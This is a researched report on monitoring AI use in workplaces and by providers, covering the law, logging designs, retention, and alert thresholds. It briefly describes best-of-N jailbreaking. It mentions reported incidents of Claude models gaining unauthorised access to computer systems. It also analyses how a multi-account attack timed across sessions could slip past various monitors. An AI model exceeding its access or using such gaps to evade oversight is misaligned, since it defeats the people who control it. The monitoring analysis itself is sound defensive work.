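Federal law does not generally require private employers to announce monitoring, but some states do. New York requires private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to give new employees written notice, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. The attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Connecticut and Delaware also have notice laws. California's consumer privacy law requires larger businesses to tell employees what kinds of personal information they collect and why. These laws can cover AI use without mentioning it, because sending prompts to an online chatbot is a form of internet use.

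European notices must include much more. Under the GDPR, employers and AI providers must tell people, among other things, the purpose and legal basis of the monitoring, who will receive the data, how long it will be kept, and what rights they have. PPC Land reports that Amazon did not contest findings that it had failed to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policy.

French companies with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult their works council before deciding to introduce a way of monitoring staff. Courts can enforce such duties by stopping a project. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's introduction of new AI tools because the company had begun using them before the works council consultation had finished.

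Secret monitoring is lawful only in exceptional cases. In López Ribalda v. Spain (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted ten days of hidden filming in a supermarket whose manager suspected serious theft. That case might support secretly examining a few accounts when there is strong evidence of misuse, but not keeping a permanent log that users don't know about.

### Who may read the record

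Permission to collect prompts doesn't give everyone in an organisation permission to read them. Outside reviewers are a particular problem. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

When an organisation hires a vendor to scan its AI logs, the risk under California's wiretap law may depend on what the vendor is able to do with the data. *Eavesdropping by Algorithm* describes a split among the courts. Some ask whether the vendor merely acts as an extension of the company that hired it, while others ask whether the vendor could use the data for its own purposes, even if it doesn't. The organisation should therefore ban such use in the contract and, if possible, make it technically impossible.

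An employer can also run into legal trouble when it gets its staff's prompts from an AI provider. Before the Supreme Court ruled on Quon's case, a federal appeals court held that the pager company had broken the Stored Communications Act by giving the city his messages. The Act lets a storage service disclose messages with its customer's consent, but a messaging service needs consent from the sender or recipient, and the city was only the customer. Nobody has settled whether a workplace chatbot is a storage service or a messaging service. An employer can avoid most of this uncertainty by getting staff's consent to retrieve their conversations.

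American labour law limits what employers may look for when they monitor staff. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and employers may not spy on that activity. Staff may well ask a chatbot to help with a petition about overtime, so a rule that flags words such as "union" or "strike" would risk a complaint. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board urged the board to presume that much intrusive electronic monitoring is unlawful. A successor withdrew that memo in February 2025, but the ban on spying on organising remains because it comes from the statute.

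Whistleblowers have separate protections. US federal agencies may not retaliate against employees for disclosing wrongdoing through lawful channels, and a Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids anyone from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the commission. In 2012, as the Food and Drug Administration faced criticism for monitoring its own scientists, the federal office that protects whistleblowers warned agencies against monitoring aimed at protected disclosures. A 2019 EU directive requires reporting channels to keep the reporter's identity confidential. If an employee uses the company's chatbot to draft a complaint about their manager, that manager should not be able to read the log.

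France's highest court for employment disputes, the Cour de cassation, ruled in 2001 that an employer may not read messages an employee has marked as personal, even on a work computer. Later rulings allow employers to open unmarked files, which are presumed to be professional. By analogy, staff could mark an AI chat as personal, and the logging system would need a way to keep the employer from reading it.

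### How long to keep it

Amazon lost its French appeal on retention. It had kept all its quality and productivity measurements for 31 days, and the court found that it had not shown why it needed every one of them for so long. The regulator in that case recommends keeping ordinary security access logs for six months to a year. Investigators often discover a break-in months after it happened, whereas a shift manager has little use for last month's scanning speeds. An employer in Europe should therefore justify the retention period for each kind of AI record separately, according to its purpose.

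The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to build in automatic logging. The logs must record events that help people identify risks and check how the system operates. Both the maker and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Employers therefore can't yet cite them as a reason to record staff. Even after 2027, a chatbot that staff use to draft emails will not normally be high-risk, and the Act requires event logs rather than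 a copy of every conversation.

However, the monitoring software may itself be high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A model that reads staff prompts and gives each person a risk score could well fit that description. If so, the employer would have to tell workers and their representatives before using it, and keep its logs.

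The United States has no general law on how long to keep AI logs, though some regulated industries have record-keeping rules. Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must also keep relevant evidence, even if it is due for routine deletion.

A copyright lawsuit disrupted OpenAI's deletion of user data. The New York Times and other publishers had sued the company, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to reconsider the order. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users wanted to delete chats because they had infringed copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

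The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order Wang signed on 9 October. But Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that logs saved under the earlier order stayed accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from certain flagged accounts. For about four months, a legal dispute in which most users had no part kept OpenAI from deleting chats as it usually promised. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, whose text it never stored and so could not preserve or hand over.

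### When to hand the record to the authorities

The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits companies that offer communications services to the public from disclosing the contents of messages. Consent is one exception. Another lets a company disclose messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) point to a further exception for messages that a company obtained inadvertently and that seem to relate to a crime. A provider that deliberately scans for misuse may have difficulty showing that it obtained the messages inadvertently.

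The emergency exception permits disclosure but does not require it. Without an emergency, the police normally need a warrant to obtain contents. They can ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek one. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received only two legal demands for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received 20 demands for details such as names and email addresses, but no emergency requests.

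All this assumes that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, and lawyers disagree on whether it does. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. Courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for over twenty years, even though no human is at the other end. Pfefferkorn also notes that a federal agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for OpenAI data, but accepts that the agent may have copied the wording from an older application.

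In a recent decision, however, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The case followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Survivors, families and the provincial government sued OpenAI, which had banned the shooter's first account in June 2025 without alerting the police. OpenAI tried to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed, but on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of them released, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her finding is narrower than a ruling that the Act does not apply, and it concerned documents in a court file. Another judge could disagree after hearing fuller argument.

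If the Act does not cover chatbots, an AI provider is freer to volunteer conversations to the police. Parties to lawsuits could also obtain strangers' chats more easily, because the Act generally stops the providers it covers from giving message contents to private litigants. The Fourth Amendment might still require the police to get a warrant. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Chatrie v. United States weakens the claim that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system, although the decision never mentions AI.

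Child sexual abuse material is different because a service that learns of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The service must also preserve what it reported for a year. The law doesn't require services to search for the material, but many do. Anthropic, for example, uses hash-matching on uploaded images, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

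This duty falls on the same kinds of service that the Stored Communications Act regulates, so a ruling that chatbots are outside that Act could cast doubt on the reporting duty too. An ordinary employer may not be such a service, but if it finds this material in its logs, it should still contact the police or the national centre at once. It should not share the file to get advice, because possessing or sending it is a crime.

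In Europe, the Digital Services Act also requires a service that stores content for users to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Anthropic accepts that the law covers some parts of Claude.ai, but does not count the whole service. It is therefore unclear how far the duty extends to private chats, but a provider could be required to report a threat in Europe when reporting the same threat would be optional in the United States.

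More monitoring may also bring more liability. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege negligence, and their case is stronger because OpenAI had already noticed and banned the account. If such suits succeed, a provider that detects a threat and does nothing could be worse off in court than one that never looked. This is a good reason to decide who will act on serious alerts before monitoring begins.

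### When the other side in a lawsuit asks

American courts treat AI logs much like emails. In the copyright case against OpenAI, Judge Stein upheld an order for the company to hand over 20 million chat logs (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI had proposed producing only the conversations that involved the publishers. The court thought anonymising the logs and restricting access to them would protect users well enough (Susskind, 2026, *Discoverability of AI Data*). In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*).

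The same court refused to make The New York Times hand over logs of its own staff's AI use. Susskind reports that Wang found the logs irrelevant to the central issue. Checking more than 80,000 entries for confidential legal material would also have taken an estimated 1,300 hours and cost over $1 million. An employer whose AI use is central to a dispute should not expect the same protection.

Chats about legal problems are also less private than many people assume. FBI agents seized 31 documents from a fraud defendant's home that recorded his conversations with Claude about his defence. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps talks between lawyers and clients secret, did not cover the documents, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data.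 The separate protection for material prepared for litigation did not apply either, because the defendant's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude.

The decision left open whether chats would be protected if a lawyer had directed them or if the tool was not public, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The WLF contrasts it with Warner v. Gilbarco, in which a court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT work of a litigant who was representing herself. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning also applies to some business products, especially if staff who are not lawyers ask them legal questions. Employers can reduce the risk by giving the legal department a separate workspace that the security team cannot read.

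Keeping no record of prompts can also cause problems. In one case described in Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), an expert witness's team used AI to choose which documents she would read. The judge ruled that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so her side had to disclose them, but nobody had kept a complete record.

### One firm, two offices

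Suppose a consulting firm has 300 staff in New York and 200 in Paris. It wants to log every prompt and answer in its approved chatbot for a year to find leaks of client data. An outside vendor will scan the logs, and the security team in New York will read whatever the vendor flags.

| | New York | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Write a policy and check the vendor's contract | Also assess the privacy risks in writing and consult the works council |
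| Notice | Give written notice, collect acknowledgements and post the notice | Give each person a full GDPR notice |
| What to log | Can keep full conversations | Record basic details for everyone, and keep content only where there is a specific reason |
| Who reads it | Security staff, with no searches for labour organising | A few named people, with a way to respect chats marked personal |
| Retention | One year is possible, unless a lawsuit requires longer | A period justified for each kind of record, probably much shorter for harmless conversations |

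In New York, the plan mainly needs added paperwork, not a redesign. State law requires notice when staff are hired, but the firm should collect acknowledgements from existing staff too, because they also serve as evidence of consent under federal law. If some of the New York staff work from Connecticut or California, the firm must also check those states' rules.

In Paris the firm should change the system itself. It could scan prompts for client names and confidential files as people send them, keep the text around a match and discard the rest within days. This would still catch most careless leaks, and it would give the firm a good answer when a regulator asks whether a less intrusive method would work. It would be worse at finding someone who leaks a little at a time in innocent wording, because staff could not search old conversations. The firm could keep more text from a small group with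 access to its most sensitive files, if it can explain why that group needs closer attention.

Letting the New York team read French alerts also counts as sending personal data outside the EU, so the firm needs an approved legal arrangement for the transfer. It could avoid most transfers by having someone in Paris review the alerts. Even if the firm stores the logs in France, a US court hearing a lawsuit can order it to produce them if it controls them.

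## Choosing what to record, where to keep it and for how long

An organisation that may lawfully monitor AI use still has to decide how much of it to record. A fuller record lets investigators detect more kinds of misuse, but it also exposes more private material to anyone who reads it, steals it or obtains it through a court. Where the record is stored largely determines who can read it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about these questions, and business customers pushed both companies towards leaving the logs on the customers' own systems.

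### From log-in times to agent traces

The least intrusive record is metadata, the facts about an interaction other than its content: which account used which model, when, from what network address, and how much text passed each way. Metadata is useful for detecting stolen accounts. If an accountant's account normally sends twenty short requests a day and then sends nine thousand overnight from another continent, an investigator can suspect theft without reading them. But metadata can't show whether someone is writing a crime novel or planning a crime. The workplace equivalent is an access log of log-ins, door entries and opened files.

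A slightly fuller record adds safety flags. A classifier checks each request as it arrives, and the system keeps the result, such as "fraud, medium severity", but discards the text. For API customers with an ordinary zero data retention agreement, Anthropic keeps classifier results to enforce its usage policy, but stores prompts and outputs only where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. Flags reveal users who repeatedly trigger the same classifier, but nobody can check afterwards whether a flag was right. A reviewer handling an appeal sees only the label, and engineers can't run an improved classifier on last month's conversations. A workplace tool has the same strengths and weaknesses if it records that it blocked a file containing card numbers but keeps no copy of the file.

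Summaries with identities removed show analysts what people are doing but not who is doing it. For example, a workplace report might show that the sales department sent 300 files to outside addresses last month, without naming the senders. Analysts can use such summaries to notice a new kind of misuse, but to stop it they need another record that identifies the people responsible.

Full prompts and outputs let an investigator check a flag, reconstruct a conversation and search old text for a trick discovered later. The equivalent in an insider threat programme is copies of staff emails and chats.

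The most intrusive record is a full agent trace. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself, and the trace lists every command, web page, file and result along the way. The closest workplace practices are keystroke recording and screen capture. If a user types "fix the billing error" and the agent takes 400 actions, a log of prompts would omit nearly everything that happened. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* refers to three incidents that the company reported in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Investigators would struggle to explain such an incident from the user's instruction alone. But a trace also includes whatever the agent came across, including customer records and passwords, and much of it may concern people who never used the AI.

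Insider threat cases suggest that even basic records can be very useful once investigators know what to look for. Printing records and email contacts identified Reality Winner, and server logs showed what Chelsea Manning had searched for. This applies only partly to AI. A record of the copying is often enough to investigate a leaked document because the harm happens outside the monitored system. When someone uses a model to write a phishing email, the text itself is the evidence, and metadata shows only that someone used the model.

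### Clio: summaries without names

The best-documented system based on anonymous summaries is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in five steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and notes its topic, language and length. It also summarises what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups neighbouring summaries into clusters.
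3. Claude reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and description for it, again without private details.
4. Clio drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.
5. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from "programming" to, say, "fixing errors in web pages".

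Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. In real use, it exposed a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. The accounts' prompts resembled one another, but no single conversation looked like a clear violation. Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes by its ordinary classifiers, which had flagged harmless questions about Dungeons & Dragons and missed some harmful requests for translation.

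The 94% figure shows that Clio is good at mapping common topics. It is little evidence of Clio's recall for rare misuse, which the fourth step deliberately makes harder to find. Conversations from a lone user planning a poisoning will normally end up in a large cluster of chemistry questions, or in one so small that Clio drops it. So Clio is suited to finding spam and other abuse that many accounts commit in the same way, but not the rare, serious cases for which insider threat programmes exist. To catch those cases, the summarising system of Sumers and colleagues keeps each summary linked to a user, which gives up some of the privacy Clio provides.

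Clio also requires retention, because conversations have to be kept until it analyses them. Anthropic excluded organisations with zero data retention from the analysis.

### What an employer can collect

An employer can get records of AI use from the provider or from its own devices and networks. Providers supply them through compliance interfaces such as Anthropic's Compliance API and OpenAI's Compliance Log Platform. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* includes a log format for apps, which connect ChatGPT to services such as Google Drive, GitHub and Outlook. App records matter because a conversation alone may not show which documents ChatGPT fetched.

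The employer should check who can delete the conversations. When OpenAI explained its retention rules in response to The New York Times' demands for data, administrators controlled how long ChatGPT Enterprise kept content. On the smaller ChatGPT Team plan, each user controlled whether their own conversations were kept, so a careful thief could have deleted the evidence.

Data loss prevention tools can check prompts as well as emails and files. They look for patterns such as card numbers, for labels such as "confidential", or for passages that match a protected document. They can then block the prompt, warn the employee or remove the sensitive part. The employer can keep the whole prompt, only the matching passage, or just a note that there was a match. It can also keep a hash of an uploaded file instead of a readable copy, which lets an investigator confirm later that someone uploaded that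 exact file.

These tools can cover personal AI accounts on company devices, which a compliance interface can't reach. They are weak against someone who retypes a secret plan in their own words, and they may miss most of what an agent does on a provider's servers. An employer mainly worried about careless leaks can probably keep only the matching passages for most staff, and keep full traces only for agents that can change important systems.

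### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

In 2026 Anthropic decided that flags alone were no longer enough for its strongest models, which it calls Mythos-class. From 9 June, any organisation using one had to let Anthropic or a cloud provider keep its prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule affected only customers who had negotiated zero data retention, the strictest privacy terms. Consumers saw no change because the company already kept their conversations. The affected customers could turn retention on for one workspace and keep zero data retention for older models elsewhere.

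Anthropic's reason was to detect misuse that spans several sessions. One example it gave was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Hundreds of near-copies stand out even though each request may look unremarkable. Espionage and extortion campaigns spread over even more requests. Anthropic also cited stolen log-ins, which are hard to notice unless software can compare an account's behaviour today with last week's.

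This argument shows that someone has to store some data. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), makes the similar point that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. But the argument doesn't show that the provider has to store the data, or that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic claims to need only "a meaningful period of time".

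Many businesses accepted the security case and still couldn't use the models. A bank or hospital that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms also handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. The businesses generally didn't mind someone reviewing a flagged conversation, but they objected to the reviewer working for Anthropic.

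In a risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that its data logging requirement would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar requirement, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would not adopt one.

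### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access and what security tools can detect. Together, these questions may point to a planned attack. Private Safety Processing would let software look for such patterns while the customer kept the text.

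*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, explains the mechanism based on the implementation guide. When a classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. The customer must not set that storage to delete the records earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the location, but no copy. If the customer uses its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

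When automated checks find a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and can share conversations with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI makes exceptions to zero data retention. It keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, because it must report apparent abuse material. Zero data retention covers approved business customers, not people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI can withdraw it from a customer for particular models after written notice. In some of those cases, OpenAI keeps encrypted content on its own systems and excludes it from human review unless the law requires such review. It may also keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and have people read them, if it needs to investigate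 or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can therefore impose something close to Anthropic's rule on individual customers.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The Wall Street Journal saw OpenAI's preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic responded the next day by saying that customers could keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud, as 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026) reports. OpenAI's preview may have hastened Anthropic's announcement, but it probably did not prompt the design, which Anthropic had worked on with more than 100 customers.

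On 1 September Anthropic announced the design as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this material for signs of stolen log-ins and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

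Anthropic has backed away from its data retention requirement, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, but only for some customers. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps 30-day retention as the default for every listed model, including Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible organisations got zero data retention on the Fable models for their internal applications until the new system was ready for them. For these customers, Anthropic still checked individual requests but temporarily gave up the cross-session detection that it had called essential in August. It probably judged the risk tolerable because they were established companies rather than anonymous accounts.

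Both systems are now in use, though neither is available to everyone. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September. It had promised a technical white paper that month, which has evidently appeared, since its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Expands Availability of AI Safety Monitoring With Zero Data Retention* (2026) reported on 23 November that Anthropic was opening its system to eligible customers as a public beta. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that support for Microsoft's cloud service was still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, runs the safeguards.

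| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | Since 9 June 2026 | In phases since 22 September | Public beta since November |
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can add its own if eligible | The customer can add its own | The customer |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations, through a controlled process | Category and severity of an alert | No prompts or responses |
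| Who reviews flags | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer's security team |
| Main exceptions | Less capable models, and longer storage for flagged or legally required data | Possible child abuse images, and customers whom OpenAI excludes | Less capable models, and customers with temporary zero data retention |

### Who does the work, and who can check

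In both of the newer systems, "zero data retention" means that the provider keeps no copy. The customer now keeps the text, often for weeks. According to Gogia, the companies' positions in August differed over evidence: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. By November Anthropic had moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

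Customers therefore have the new job of reading alerts. An alert that nobody reads is as ineffective as the memos written by Teixeira's supervisors. A large bank probably has a trained team for this work, but a forty-person firm may not. Security Arsenal, a security company, warns that Anthropic's safeguards protect only customers who configure, verify and monitor them.

The customer has one large advantage as a reviewer because it knows its staff. If an alert concerns an odd request from an engineer's account, the security team can check the engineer's duties or phone the engineer and ask. The customer can therefore supply much of the personal knowledge that insider threat programmes depend on and AI providers lack.

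Employees may gain less privacy than the name suggests. Their own company sets the access rules, so it may be able to read a log that no one at OpenAI or Anthropic can. An employee who asks a work chatbot about a medical problem may worry far more about their manager reading the question than about someone at the AI provider reading it.

A customer also has to take a good deal on trust, because the monitoring software must process readable text at some point. Gogia thought the design entirely feasible but hard to verify. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk abstract by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private computing team, names two technologies that could help. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a machine that the operator can't look into. Remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic evidence of which software is running there. The abstract also lists unsolved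 problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because the customer has checked one version and the provider now wants to run another.

### One attack, five sessions, three accounts

Suppose a thief has stolen the log-ins of three employees at an engineering firm and uses the firm's AI service to prepare a break-in at one of its suppliers.

- On day 1, account A asks which known weaknesses affect a certain brand of remote-access software.
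- On day 4, account B asks for a script that checks which servers run an old version of it.
- On day 9, account A asks what a common security product fails to record.
- On day 15, account C has an agent try a list of passwords on a log-in page and says it is testing the firm's own site.
- On day 20, account C asks for a script that compresses large folders and uploads them every night, supposedly as a backup.

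An honest administrator might make any of these requests. In this example, a classifier that judges each request separately flags only the password test, at low severity.

| Arrangement | What software can compare | What people find out |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Times, volumes and network addresses | Three staff accounts may share a strange address, for unknown reasons |
| Safety flags only | One low-severity flag | Account C made a borderline request |
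| Clio | Five summaries among thousands of ordinary technical requests | Probably nothing |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | The text of all five sessions | An approved Anthropic reviewer can read what the software flags |
| Private Safety Processing | The interactions that a classifier or sampling rule selected | The firm gets the full alert, and OpenAI its category and severity |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The text of every session within the rolling window | The firm gets a report without prompts or responses, then looks up the text itself |
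| The firm's own agent traces | Every command the agent ran | The log-in page belongs to the supplier |

Whether Private Safety Processing would connect the sessions depends on how many it stores. Suppose that classifiers refer only the password test, that the sampling rule picks one in ten of the other interactions, and that each session counts as one interaction. The system then has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of storing at least one of the other four sessions, and a one in ten thousand chance of storing all four. OpenAI can improve these odds by having its classifiers refer mildly suspicious interactions as well as clear violations, but it would then also store more innocent ones.

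The length of the window matters as much. In this example, all five sessions fall within 20 days. If the thief spread them evenly over 90 days, a 30-day window would never contain more than two. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of its rolling window. Secrecy may stop attackers from planning around the window, but it also means customers can't work out what they would miss.

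The case is harder to detect if the three stolen accounts belong to three different companies. A provider that holds everyone's logs can compare them. If each company holds its own, no security team can see more than two of the five sessions, and linking the sessions depends on what the provider's software may carry from one customer to another. OpenAI would at least receive a category and severity for each alert, but perhaps none of the three parts is suspicious enough to trigger one. This is probably the greatest loss of detection from moving logs to customers, and neither company said in its announcement how large it is.

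Customer storage also works badly if the customer is the offender. A criminal who runs a front company would review the alerts about their own activity. Both providers limit this risk by approving customers individually, and they keep automated checks and the power to restrict an account.

### Protecting the log from its readers

Outsiders may target a store of prompts, and insiders may be tempted to misuse it. According to The Next Web, Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police. The police who misused the data had authorised access to it, so the monitoring system had created an insider threat.

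The most obvious protection is to restrict who can read the log. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. An employer can copy this by naming a few reviewers and requiring them to enter a case number before opening each conversation. It should also prevent the people who administer the storage from reading its contents. Snowden was an administrator, and his job gave him a plausible reason to be almost anywhere on the network.

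Anthropic also records every time a reviewer opens a conversation, in a log that reviewers can't suppress or change. A common way to build such a log is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Altering an old entry then breaks the chain from that point on, and a copy of the latest fingerprint held elsewhere exposes the change. But the log deters snooping only if somebody outside the review team reads it. A monthly check of a few random entries, in which reviewers have to explain why they opened each conversation, would take little effort.

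Deletion should be automatic, because staff who have to decide to delete something tend to keep it in case it proves useful. Under its rule, Anthropic deletes data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires the company to keep it. Exceptions like these need an end date or a regular review, since a false alarm could otherwise preserve an innocent person's conversation far longer than everyone else's. Customers of Private Safety Processing must also align their own deletion policies with its 30-day period, and Convective advises them to treat the encrypted records as covered by those policies.

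Keeping every record for the same period is hard to justify. Thirty days is ample for an attack that an agent completes in an afternoon, but Snowden copied files for almost eleven months before the first story appeared, and Teixeira posted secrets for over a year. A 30-day store would have held only a fraction of the records in either case. Keeping every conversation for a year would cover all of Snowden's copying and most of Teixeira's posts, but it would intrude heavily on privacy. An employer could keep metadata and flags for a year, ordinary conversations for 30 days, and the text around a flag until someone closes the case. An analyst who finds a suspicious conversation in December could then see that the same account set off similar flags in March and July, even though the text from those months is gone.

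## Setting alert thresholds that reviewers can handle

Most monitoring software gives each event, session or account a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse, but it also flags more innocent people, and reviewers have limited time. When serious harm is rare, even a strict-looking threshold can leave reviewers with thousands of false alarms.

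### Why most alerts about rare harm are false

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, depends on the base rate (b), recall (r) and the false positive rate (f). Out of N accounts, N × b are harmful, and the system flags a fraction r of them. The other N × (1 − b) are harmless, and the system flags a fraction f of those. Dividing the harmful flagged accounts by all the flagged accounts gives:

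precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When harm is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so there are about f / (b × r) false alerts for every true one. Suppose one account in 10,000 is harmful and recall is 90%. For at least half of the alerts to be right, the false positive rate can be no higher than about 0.009%, or one harmless account in 11,000. Better recall does little for precision, since raising it from 90% to 100% adds only a ninth to the true alerts. Lowering the false positive rate helps more, because halving it halves the number of false alerts.

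The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied this arithmetic to lie detector tests for staff at US security agencies. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice.

| Aim of the threshold | Spies who fail the test | Innocent people who fail | Innocent share of all who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
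| Catch most spies | 8 of 10 | about 1,600 | 99.5% |
| Spare innocent people | 2 of 10 | about 40 | 95% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At one setting, the agency has to investigate 1,600 loyal employees to find eight spies. A setting that flags fewer people lets eight spies pass, and 19 of every 20 people who fail are still innocent.

A higher base rate makes a much larger difference. The National Research Council also considered a weaker test that catches half of the people who lie. If investigators give it to suspects who each have a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty. If an agency gives it to staff of whom one in 1,000 is a threat, only 0.4% of those who fail are threats.

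An AI log can be poor for screening everyone but very good for following up a tip. An employer that knows a document has leaked, and that six people uploaded it to a chatbot, can learn a lot from a fairly crude search of their conversations. Investigators found Reality Winner in a similar way.

Base rates also differ between kinds of misconduct. The National Research Council points out that careless disclosure of secrets is probably far more common than espionage. Similarly, an employer will probably find many people who paste client data into a chatbot to save time and almost nobody who uses one to plan sabotage. A detector for careless pasting can be useful even with quite a high false positive rate, but a detector for sabotage must have a low one, so the same threshold won't suit both.

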